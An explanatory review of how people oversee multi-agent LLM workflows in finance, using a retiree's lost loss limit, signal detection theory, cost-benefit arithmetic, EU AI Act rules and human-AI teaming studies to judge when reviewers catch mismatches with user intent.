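# Human oversight of multi-agent LLM workflows in high-risk financial decisions: how users judge whether outputs match their intent

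## What a human reviewer of a financial agent workflow has to judge

In a financial agent workflow with human oversight, software built on large language models (LLMs) does research and analysis and makes a recommendation, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to written instructions. The recommendation may concern a loan, a share purchase or a savings plan. The reviewer must judge whether it does what they, or the client they act for, wanted. Checking the facts is not enough, because a recommendation can be entirely accurate and still be wrong for the person it affects. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Wisdom of Agent Crowds*, list finance with healthcare among the high-risk settings where human participation and a match between systems and human intentions remain crucial.

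### Agents and handoffs

An agent is a language model that carries out steps towards a goal, often using tools such as search or a calculator. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, calls the tools, tracks progress and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. A person doesn't have to steer each step. In a multi-agent workflow, several agents with different roles pass work to one another before a person sees anything. Each transfer from one agent to the next is called a handoff.

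*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) models a multi-agent workflow on a trading firm. Four analyst agents first work in parallel. One reads financial statements and insider transactions, one gauges the mood on social media, one follows the news, and one computes technical indicators, which are statistics drawn from past prices and trading volumes. Each writes a short report. Two researcher agents, one arguing for the investment and one against it, read the reports and debate for several rounds, after which a facilitator agent picks the prevailing view and records it. A trader agent then decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and gives written reasons. Three risk agents (one risk-seeking, one neutral, one cautious) debate the trader's plan, and a fund manager agent decides what to adjust, approves the trade and executes it.

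Every role in the published TradingAgents design, including the fund manager, is filled by an agent. TradingAgents therefore shows the system a human reviewer would face but offers no evidence about how well reviewers cope with it. A single prediction takes 11 language model calls and more than 20 tool calls, and a person who replaced the fund manager would see the end of that chain.

Xiao and colleagues warn that agents communicating only in free-flowing conversation can produce a "telephone effect", in which details drop out and early information becomes distorted as the exchange grows longer. They therefore have agents exchange structured reports and keep free conversation for the debates. This is sensible, but a structured report preserves only the information it has fields for. If the form has a field for "risk level" but none for "largest acceptable loss", a precise limit is lost at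 the first handoff, even though the report looks complete. The experiments also don't isolate the benefit of structured reports, because they compare the system with five conventional trading strategies, not with the same agents in free conversation.

Those experiments also measured trading performance rather than fit with a person's goals. In a simulation on market data from January to March 2024, the system returned between 23% and 27% on Apple, Alphabet and Amazon shares, while holding Apple lost about 5%. The Sharpe ratio, which divides return above a safe rate by volatility, reached 8.21 on Apple. Xiao and colleagues regard anything above 3 as excellent, and they attribute the 8.21 to a period with few price falls. The test involved no client, and the risk agents' brief refers to the firm's own risk tolerance and investment objectives, so even a longer and tougher trial of the same kind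 would not show whether the trades suited a particular saver.

### When an accurate memo is the wrong memo

Intent here means what the user wants from the task, including limits and preferences the user never stated. A mismatch is an output that does not serve that intent. In finance, the most familiar standard for a match is suitability, which is how well a recommendation fits a client's goals, financial resources, time horizon and willingness to bear loss.

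A mismatch can occur without a factual error, and vice versa. A memo may get a fund's launch year wrong and still propose a plan that suits the client perfectly. The more troublesome case for a reviewer is a factually correct memo whose plan doesn't suit the client.

A retiree with £200,000 wants a monthly income, needs the money back in three years and cannot accept a loss above 10%. She gives this information to an agent workflow, which handles the loss limit as follows.

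| Stage | What it receives about loss | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | "I can't lose more than 10%" | Maximum loss: 10% |
| Profile agent | Maximum loss: 10% | Risk level: moderate |
| Portfolio agent | Risk level: moderate | Half shares, half bonds |
| Memo agent | Half shares, half bonds, moderate risk | "A moderate-risk portfolio with monthly income" |

The final memo recommends putting £100,000 into share funds and £100,000 into bond funds, with an expected income of £600 a month. Every statement in it is true. It gives the funds' charges and past yields correctly, and an even split does count as moderate on the firm's risk scale.

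If shares fell by 30% and bonds by 5% in a bad year, the share funds would lose £30,000 and the bond funds £5,000. The total loss of £35,000, or 17.5% of her savings, would exceed her £20,000 limit. To stay within that limit in the same year, a portfolio could hold no more than £40,000, a fifth of the money, in shares. Because she needs the money in three years, she may not have time to wait for a recovery.

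Two numbers would be enough for her to notice the problem: her own limit in pounds, and an estimate in pounds of what the recommended portfolio could lose over the same three years. She needs no financial training to compare £20,000 with £35,000. The memo gives neither number and instead uses the word "moderate", which will not alarm her, since many people who cannot afford to lose a tenth of their savings would call themselves moderate investors.

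Even this display would leave out one part of her intent. If the funds earn less than £600 a month, the difference has to come out of her capital, and she never said whether that counts towards the 10%. She may not have thought about it. Comparing documents can't reveal a preference that none of them contain, so a person or an agent has to ask her.

### Noticing, locating, correcting

A reviewer has to notice that there is a problem, find its source and correct it. They may succeed at one step and still fail at the next.

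The retiree might notice a problem, perhaps because a friend remarks that half her savings will be in shares. To find the source, she would need the trace (the record of the agents' plan, actions and stated reasons), or at least the entry in which "maximum loss: 10%" became "risk level: moderate". Without either, she can reject the memo but can only guess at the cause. She might naturally guess that the portfolio agent chose badly and ask for "something safer". The workflow would then select a portfolio to fit a different vague phrase.

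Correcting the error means restoring the 10% limit at the profile stage and rerunning every later stage. If she or an adviser only replaces "moderate" with "cautious" in the final memo, the funds stay the same. In chained work, a fault often becomes visible several handoffs after the stage where someone can repair it.

### Errors a reviewer can check and errors that take judgement

How easily a reviewer notices an error depends a good deal on what kind it is. A reviewer can find a checkable error by comparing two pieces of information on the screen, but can find a judgement error only by asking whether the reasoning or the choice of factors was sound. This distinction matters in both credit decisions and investment advice, and which kind an error is depends partly on the interface. The retiree's lost limit is a checkable error if the screen shows her original instruction beside the projected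 loss. If it shows only the memo, she has to think to ask whether "moderate" was a fair reading of her wishes.

Other errors remain matters of judgement however much the screen shows. The log that Xiao and colleagues published for Apple shares on 19 November 2024 contains a good specimen. The technical analyst agent retrieved the Commodity Channel Index, or CCI, which measures how far a price stands from its recent average:

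CCI = (p − m) / (0.015 × d)

In this formula, p is the day's typical price, m is the average of such prices over a chosen window, and d is their average distance from m. The agent's data started on 4 November, so the window on 5 November would hold just two prices. If the second is higher, it is above the average by half the gap between them, and d is also half the gap. The index is therefore 1/0.015, or 66.67, however much the price rose. The log shows 66.67 for that day. It has no value for 4 November, when the formula would divide zero by zero. Four prices always give 133.33 when only the latest is above their average, which matches the peak on 7 November.

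The formula produces these figures when it has almost no price history to work with. The agent interpreted them as a strong deviation from the average price and a possible sign of an "overbought" share, and suggested that the missing value might reflect a lack of trading. Its summary for the other agents repeated the 7 November peak as a sign of strong upward movement. A reviewer who compared the report with the tool's output would find that they agree. To spot the problem, the reviewer would have to ask whether two or four days of prices can support the agent's interpretation, which takes some knowledge of how the index works. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) requires financial data, computations and records to keep their conventions, timing and provenance from step to step, and the length of the window is the kind of detail this requirement is meant to preserve.

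### Trust and reliance

Whether a reviewer looks that closely may depend on how far they trust the system, but the damage comes from reliance. Trust is a user's view of how competent and reliable a system is, whereas reliance is acting on its output. Users can have one without the other. A busy loan officer may have a low opinion of a tool but approve its recommendations anyway because there are forty more to review that morning. A client may admire the same tool but turn down its advice because a relative disagrees.

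A trust questionnaire measures only users' attitudes. To study overreliance, which means users accepting outputs they should have rejected, researchers have to plant or identify faulty outputs and observe what people do with them. The share of faulty outputs that people reject is the detection rate. Researchers also need the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that the same people reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect detection rate but would be useless for telling sound outputs from faulty ones.

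### Whose goals count

The retiree is a retail client, and she judges a recommendation against her own goals. She knows best what she wants, but she may be unable to tell what a half-and-half portfolio does in a bad year. A professional reviewer, such as a portfolio manager, usually knows what such a portfolio can lose but judges it against a client's mandate, the written statement of what the manager may do with the money. If the mandate on file already says "moderate risk", the manager sees that the portfolio matches it and signs. The manager has done the check correctly, but the retiree still has the wrong investment. Professional expertise protects her only if her limit was passed on accurately at every earlier handoff.

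Other professionals check work against a firm's policy rather than an individual client's wishes. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes an example built at the American card company Discover. One "crew" of agents develops statistical models, such as models for approving credit cards, and a second crew reviews them. A human can step in. Within the review crew, one agent checks whether the model's documentation complies with requirements, while others replicate the model, examine whether it is conceptually sound and analyse its outcomes. A person overseeing this crew would face both kinds of error. They could find a missing section by checking the documentation against the list of required sections, but they would have to use their own judgement to decide whether the model is conceptually sound. A reviewer who sees a tidy compliance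 report may be tempted to accept the rest without checking it.

Experimental results from one group therefore may not apply to the other. Lay people picking investments for themselves know their own goals but have little financial knowledge, whereas credit analysts have financial knowledge but know less about the goals they are meant to serve.

### What "high-risk" means in law

In ordinary speech, a high-risk decision is one where a mistake has serious consequences. The European Union's AI Act uses the term for a narrower legal category that carries duties, and its Annex III lists the uses that belong to it. These include assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, as the leasing federation Leaseurope notes for its members, and risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance. The credit entry exempts fraud detection, but the law firm William Fry, commenting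 on the European Commission's draft guidelines, points out that the insurance entry has no such exemption, although it excludes systems used solely for claims management or product design. Annex III has no entry for investment advice or trading, so neither the retiree's workflow nor TradingAgents would be high-risk under these headings, however much money was at stake.

Having a person review a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give an example from recruitment, another listed use. A tool that ranks job candidates remains high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The same reasoning ought to apply when a credit officer signs off an agent's score.

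The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their starting date for Annex III systems at 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards meant to support them missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then, one standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

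Once the rules apply, the duty that concerns reviewers is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies;
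- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The items here cover noticing faults and the power to refuse well. There is no separate item for locating the source of a fault, although "addressing" an anomaly in a chain of agents would often require it. The stated aim of the oversight is to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which applies much more clearly to a loan applicant whom a system has treated unfairly than to a saver with an unsuitable portfolio.

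The wording also concerns what overseers are able to do, and it sets no minimum for how many faulty outputs they must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes how the Act places the duty of awareness on providers, arguing that this does not adequately address design and context as causes of overreliance. The objection is persuasive in the retiree's case, because a warning that people tend to trust computers too much would not change her memo, which would still say "moderate" and omit her 10%.

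## What theory predicts about catching mismatches

Even if Article 14 set a minimum detection rate, a reviewer's rate would depend both on how well they can tell faulty outputs from sound ones and on how readily they object. Signal detection theory, a branch of the psychology of perception, separates the two. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people overseeing AI. They call the ability to tell outputs apart "sensitivity" and the readiness to object "response bias", and they count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

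### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose that every memo gives its reviewer some degree of unease. Mismatched memos cause more of it on average, but some sound memos look odd and some mismatched ones look fine. The reviewer sets a threshold and rejects whatever exceeds it. A more suspicious reviewer has a lower threshold, which raises both the detection rate (for mismatched memos) and the false-alarm rate (for sound ones). Sensitivity, written d′, combines them:

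d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28. In the simple model that *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out, the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width whether or not a signal is present, and d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A reviewer who rejects 60% of mismatched memos and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of about 1.5. One who rejects both kinds at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however many memos they send back. (These rates are illustrative; experiments on credit decisions have measured real ones.)

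Sensitivity depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that monitoring requires the ability to notice relevant cues, and that poor interfaces, too little viewing time and gaps in attention, motivation or training can impair it. The retiree's memo omitted both her £20,000 limit and the possible £35,000 loss. If sound memos use the same wording, the reviewer cannot tell hers from them by reading the page, and d′ is 0. Telling the reviewer to be more careful would only lower the threshold. If the screen showed the two figures side by side, and reviewers then caught 95% of such mismatches with 2% false alarms, d′ would be 3.7.

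Applying the theory also requires someone to decide what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues point out that a reviewer can detect unfairness only against a chosen standard of fairness, and the same is true of intent. A portfolio manager who checks memos against a mandate of "moderate risk" may have excellent sensitivity by that standard but be unable to tell which memos match what the retiree meant.

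### How faults accumulate

The number of mismatches that reach the reviewer depends on the length of the chain. If each of five stages has a 2% chance of introducing a mismatch, independently of the others, the client's intent survives all five with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The share of faulty outputs is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

TradingAgents makes 11 model calls for one prediction. If each call is a stage with the same risk of error, about 20% of outputs would be spoiled. For a five-stage chain to spoil less than 1% of outputs, each stage could fail at most about once in 500 cases. The calculation assumes that no later stage repairs an earlier mistake, which is pessimistic if one of the agents is a competent checker.

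Independence is the weaker assumption, especially when all the agents run on the same model. Correlated errors can reduce the share of faulty memos. If all five agents made errors on exactly the same clients, only 2% of memos would be faulty. But agents that err on the same clients are of little use for checking each other's work.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

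Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models share mistakes. If two models are each right on 80% of four-choice questions and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong about 2% of the time. If they are instead both wrong on 10% of questions, and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the figure rises to about 8%. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

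Buying models from different suppliers gives limited protection against shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some answers may have leaked into the training data. Exam questions and forecasts differ from a client's wishes, but if a profile agent turns "maximum loss: 10%" into "moderate", a checking agent built on the same model may well accept the change. The same mismatch may then occur for every client who states a precise limit, and a reviewer who traces one case to its source could repair the whole batch.

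### One hundred memos

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 memos like the retiree's, and 10 of them are mismatched (9.6%, rounded up). If the reviewer catches 60% of mismatched memos and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, they flag 6 mismatched memos and 9 sound ones, so most of the flags are wrong. Of the 85 memos the reviewer approves, 4 are mismatched, or 4.7%. Review therefore cuts the client's risk of receiving a mismatched memo roughly in half.

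The same person could produce quite different results by moving the threshold. All three reviewers below have a d′ of about 1.5.

| Reviewer | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Memos flagged | Mismatches approved | Mismatched share of approved memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 2% | 30% | 5 | 7.0 | 7.3% |
| As above | 10% | 60% | 15 | 4.0 | 4.7% |
| Suspicious | 30% | 84% | 35 | 1.6 | 2.4% |

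The suspicious and hurried reviewers are equally able to tell good memos from bad, even though the suspicious reviewer's detection rate is nearly three times as high. A firm that looked only at detection rates would wrongly conclude that the suspicious reviewer was better at telling them apart. People shift their thresholds according to the rewards and penalties they face, and a reviewer whose manager complains about delays will tend towards the top row.

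### When review is worth its cost

Whether any of this pays depends on what a missed mismatch costs. Let p be the share of memos that are mismatched, H the detection rate and L the average loss when a mismatched memo goes through. Let c be the cost of reading one memo, q the share of memos flagged and k the cost of dealing with a flag. Review is worth having when

p × H × L > c + q × k

In a bad year the retiree would lose £15,000 more than she could accept. If the chance of such a year is one in ten, L is £1,500. If reading a memo costs £40 and dealing with a flag costs £100, the left side is 0.10 × 0.60 × £1,500 = £90 and the right side is £40 + 0.15 × £100 = £55. Reviewing the memos therefore gains £35 each, or £3,500 for all hundred.

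Review is worth its cost only by a thin margin. If only 5% of memos were mismatched, the benefit would fall to £45 and the cost only to £52.50, so review would lose money. It would also lose money if a proper reading took twice as long, because the cost would rise to £95. The reviewer's threshold matters too. At these prices the hurried reviewer barely breaks even, while the suspicious one gains about £5,100 on the hundred memos, because an unnecessary second look costs much less than a missed mismatch.

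These calculations assume that someone corrects every mismatch the reviewer flags, and that a second review doesn't introduce errors into sound memos. The first assumption is a strong one when each step builds on the last. An adviser who responds to a flag by just changing "moderate" to "cautious" in the final memo has spent the £100 and saved the retiree nothing. If that happened to half of the correctly flagged memos, the benefit would drop to £45, below the cost of £55.

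### The argument from speed

The calculations also assume that the reviewer has time to read. *Illusion of Control*, a paper on human oversight of generative AI in finance, argues that reviewers in automated markets don't have that time. Regulators and firms rely on a "human in the loop" to keep complex systems accountable, but the paper argues that human attention and reaction times cannot keep up with the systems' speed and autonomy, so the oversight is fragile and often illusory. Its historical examples are the collapse of Knight Capital and the 2010 Flash Crash. It proposes replacing human intervention during trading with automated safeguards: circuit breakers, limits that models must meet before approval, and agents that monitor themselves and refer only ambiguous cases to a person.

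On 1 August 2012, order-routing software at the American broker Knight Capital malfunctioned after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute, so even a prompt human response would have been expensive.

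But the order also describes failures that had little to do with speed. An internal system began emailing staff at 8:01 that morning, and the market didn't open until 9:30. Better-presented information might have saved the firm in that time. The system's 97 emails named the router and an error, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review messages of that kind. After the opening, senior staff did see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool neither displayed limits nor flagged breaches, so they had to know the limits already and notice any breach themselves. The retiree's reviewer would have the same problem, because the page shows a position without its limit.

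The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 better supports the argument from speed. A fund manager's program was selling E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that the program ran without human participation and had no price limit, so it kept selling as prices fell. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic mechanism at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving participants a chance to enter, change or cancel orders, though it runs the exchange and so has an interest in praising its own mechanism. A committee could not have decided on such a short pause in time for it to help.

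*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) uses the crash to argue that automated systems can each behave exactly as designed and still destabilize the market together. Someone reviewing the outputs of any one system that day might therefore have found nothing to flag.

Both cases involved conventional software. They are good evidence for automatic limits on fast trading, but weaker evidence that human oversight fails in finance generally.

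### Credit files and investment memos

Reaction time is not much of an objection to human oversight here, since a credit file can usually wait until tomorrow. The agents are also far slower than the programs of 2010. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) measured more than four minutes for a single TradingAgents decision. *AllPath* (2026) reports that requiring human approval in a deployed trading agent delayed its nightly self-revisions until the next morning, which the paper describes as acceptable for changes to an investment thesis.

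A high volume of memos can bring the time pressure back. One workflow that takes four minutes per memo produces 15 an hour, which a diligent person might just manage to read. Ten copies in parallel produce 150, leaving a single reviewer 24 seconds for each. The firm can control this pressure by choosing how many copies to run and how many reviewers to employ, whereas Knight could not slow the market.

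Attention is a harder problem. *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025), a framework for finance and insurance, cites psychological studies in warning against relying on human monitors where errors are rare. If better agents cut mismatches from 10% to 1%, the reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 would still raise about ten false alarms per hundred memos but would catch, on average, less than one real mismatch. About 17 of 18 objections would be groundless. A reasonable reviewer would then object less often and miss more of the remaining mismatches.

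More documentation doesn't necessarily help either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies of a web-browsing agent and concluded that describing and summarizing an agent's steps does not adequately support verification and creates "an illusion of accountability". They also note that checking can take longer than doing the task oneself, which means a larger c in the cost condition.

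The automated safeguards that Illusion of Control recommends would suit part of this slower work. A simple rule could compare a projected loss of £35,000 with a limit of £20,000 and block the memo. It would apply the check consistently and at almost no cost, but only if the agents had passed the limit along intact or the rule had direct access to the client's original instruction. Self-monitoring agents that refer only ambiguous cases to people are less promising. An agent that has confidently interpreted "10%" as "moderate" would not classify the case as ambiguous, so it would not refer it to a person.

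Some regulators have moved towards the paper's view through different reasoning. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process. In an agent workflow, that would include the handoff at which the limit disappeared.

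### Do people and AI do better together?

Adding a human reviewer to a good system can make its results worse, depending on how the reviewer handles false alarms. Of the 100 memos, 90 are sound before review. The reviewer flags 15, of which 6 are mismatched and 9 are sound. If the reviewer replaced all 15 with their own plans, repairing the 6 but spoiling the 9, only 87 memos would be sound. If they took a second look, repaired the 6 and left the 9 alone, 96 would be sound.

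Losses of this kind are common in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a memo.

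The combination of people and AI did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was the stronger of the two, but beat both by 0.46 when the people were stronger. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people's accuracy at identifying bird images rose from 81% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

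In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in the retiree's workflow. But the tasks had measurable standards of performance, whereas part of a client's intent may exist only in her head. The retiree can judge that part better than the AI can, so she is closer to the position of the bird experts than a professional who knows her only through a file.

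The average changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. However, an update by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, suggests that the problem persists. It covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction, with small human audits, so some entries may be wrong. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work was the cause.

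How people interact with the AI may matter more than these averages suggest. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. They improved by 16 to 24 percentage points depending on the model, and they improved even on questions the model could not answer by itself. In a second dataset, people received AI advice with an explanation but could not reply, and they did worse than people working alone on every item the AI got wrong. A finished memo with an "approve" button is much closer to this one-way advice than to a conversation. The datasets used different tasks and AI systems, so comparing them cannot prove that conversation made the difference, but it is a reason to let a reviewer question the agents before signing.

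People may also need feedback to learn when to trust AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people received AI explanations without this feedback, human–AI combinations performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they performed better by 0.30, although the range of uncertainty included zero and no study had varied the feedback experimentally. Berger and colleagues add that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning, and both are common in finance. A loan can take years to default, and if share prices happen not to fall during the retiree's three years, her reviewer will never find out that the memo was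 wrong.

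## What users report: usability ratings, interviews and surveys

Reviewers can say what they think of a system even if they never learn whether the memo it produced was wrong. Questionnaires, interviews and surveys collect these opinions cheaply, sometimes from thousands of people. They can show whether people would use a tool, how tiring they find it and what they complain about, but they can't measure what share of mismatches people detect, because people can only report the ones they notice.

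### A workflow that keeps the user involved

Yang and colleagues presented users with a multi-agent workflow for financial analysis, so their setting is close to the retiree's. Their design draws on the belief–desire–intention model, an account of how people and machines decide what to do. Beliefs are what someone takes to be true, desires are outcomes they want, and intentions are plans they have committed to. The retiree believes she will need her money in three years, desires a monthly income, and intends to invest only in ways that keep her losses within £20,000.

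In the workflow, an "intent alignment module" should recognise what the user wants so that the system can plan its tasks accordingly. Yang and colleagues don't explain how the module would record a limit such as 10%, or whether it shows users its interpretation for correction. The work then has three stages:

1. The user enters keywords for a financial topic, and a language model gathers background from the internet and a knowledge base. An assistant called Cothinker offers quick suggestions, and the user adds, deletes or changes material.
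2. Language models play experts from different fields and discuss the topic while the user supervises. Cothinker now contributes slower, more deliberate ideas.
3. The user drafts the report or plan, and Cothinker suggests improvements to its language, logic and originality.

The system also condenses the discussion into a mind map, updated as the work proceeds, so that users have less text to remember. Like the structured reports in TradingAgents, the mind map can keep only information that fits its structure.

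Users of this system write the final plan themselves, whereas the retiree receives a finished memo. Writing the plan gives users several chances to restore a lost limit. This design seems sensible, but the evaluation didn't measure whether users did so.

By 19 March 2025, the team had collected 58 usability questionnaires, 60 workload questionnaires and 10 interviews. They don't describe the participants' financial experience or say whether the same people filled in both questionnaires. They planted no errors in the system's output and had no comparison group doing the same work without the system. They nevertheless conclude in the abstract that the system "significantly improves" the quality of financial decisions, which they did not measure.

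### The usability score

The usability questionnaire was the System Usability Scale, or SUS. It has ten statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered ones are favourable, such as "I find this system easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are critical. If O is the sum of the five odd-numbered answers and E the sum of the five even-numbered ones, then

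SUS = 2.5 × (O − E + 20)

A user who gives every favourable statement a 4 and every critical one a 2 has O = 20 and E = 10, so the score is 75. Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. *SUS*, Brooke's retrospective on the scale he created in the 1980s for office software, gives the average score as 68. It also cites research that found reliable results with only 8 to 12 users, so 58 questionnaires were more than enough for a reliable score.

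Yang and colleagues don't publish the average score, though, so nobody can compare their system with the usual 68. They call its usability "moderate" in the body of the paper but write in the abstract that the system "performs well".

A system could get an excellent score even if its users' detection rate was zero. If the retiree found the software pleasant and didn't realise that her portfolio could lose £35,000, she could give it the full 100 points. The statement closest to trust, "I feel confident using this system", is about operating the software, which she might well feel confident doing. In research that Brooke cites, people who had seen a system for only five or six seconds, too little time to compare a portfolio with a loss limit, gave it scores very similar to those given after extended use.

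Brooke notes that SUS scores correlate only modestly with how well people perform their tasks. Before he created the scale, he worked on decision support for doctors and for operators diagnosing industrial faults. There he judged a system mainly by whether people reached the right conclusion with few mistakes and little effort, and gave little weight to users' opinions. A credit officer or portfolio manager checking an agent's recommendation is doing work much closer to that of those doctors and operators than to writing office email.

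### The unanswered question about intent

After the ten standard statements, the questionnaire had four questions with the options "yes", "no" and "no opinion". One asked whether the intent alignment module could recognise the user's intent and make it concrete. The others asked whether Cothinker inspired the user, whether the mind map reduced cognitive load, and whether the expert discussions revealed more novel perspectives.

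Yang and colleagues do not report answers to any of the four questions. The question about intent is the most serious omission, because it is the only questionnaire item on whether the module served its purpose. Brooke warns that adding items to SUS changes its validity, but scoring the extra questions separately avoids that problem.

Even a large majority of yes answers would have been weak evidence, because participants read in the questionnaire's introduction that the system plans tasks according to user intent and reduces cognitive load, and then answered whether it did. The wording also meant that participants could answer yes sincerely but be mistaken. The retiree, for example, could reasonably conclude from the phrase "moderate risk" in her memo that the system had recognised her intent.

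### Low workload has two explanations

The workload questionnaire was a version of the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), which Sandra Hart developed in the 1980s and which NASA describes as the gold standard for measuring subjective workload. In the procedure set out in the manual from NASA, people rate a task from 0 to 100 for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, where 0 means good and 100 poor. They then look at the scales two at a time and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times a person chooses a scale becomes its weight, w. The overall score is

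workload = Σ(w × rating) / 15

Suppose a reviewer gives these ratings and weights after checking a memo:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Frustration | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score is 780/15, or 52, and the simple average of the six ratings is 37.5. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that researchers often skip the weights to save time, and that some have found that weighted and unweighted scores correlate closely. The questionnaire that Yang and colleagues used has no pairwise comparisons, so it could produce only unweighted scores, which they don't publish either.

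Yang and colleagues also changed the NASA-TLX performance item. The original asks people how successful they think they were in accomplishing the goals of the task. The new version asks, "Were you satisfied with [the system]'s performance during use?" This replaces a question about the user's goals with one about the product. Research Collective's *The NASA-TLX and Human Factors* quotes Hart's 2006 warning that researchers need to establish the validity, sensitivity and reliability of a modified version before using it. The altered item casts doubt on Yang and colleagues' claim that their version allows comparisons of workload across fields.

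A low workload rating could mean that the screen makes checking easy, or that the user isn't checking. The retiree's memo would probably get a very low rating, but so might a display that shows her limit beside the projected loss. Workload ratings become useful to a firm once it knows what share of mismatches reviewers catch with each display. If the share is the same for two displays, the firm should choose the less tiring one.

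### What the interviews asked and what users said

The interview guide covers the subject much better than the questionnaires do. The planned interviews were 30 to 45 minutes long. The guide includes questions about whether the system's feedback matched the user's "operational intentions", and whether and in what situations it had misunderstood them. It also includes questions about whether users trusted the system's decisions and why, and whether they had been able to understand and correct its errors. These questions correspond closely to noticing, locating and correcting a fault.

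The most frequent themes in the published answers were user experience, usability and personalization, followed by stability, speed, privacy and data security. One user said, "Simple to use, but I hope it fits my habits better." Another found the system too slow at times, and a third called it smart but worried about data leaks. Some wanted a more attractive interface or quicker feedback. None of the quoted users described a misunderstood goal, a mistaken analysis or an error they had corrected. The paper's discussion of trust covers data security but not whether the analysis was trustworthy.

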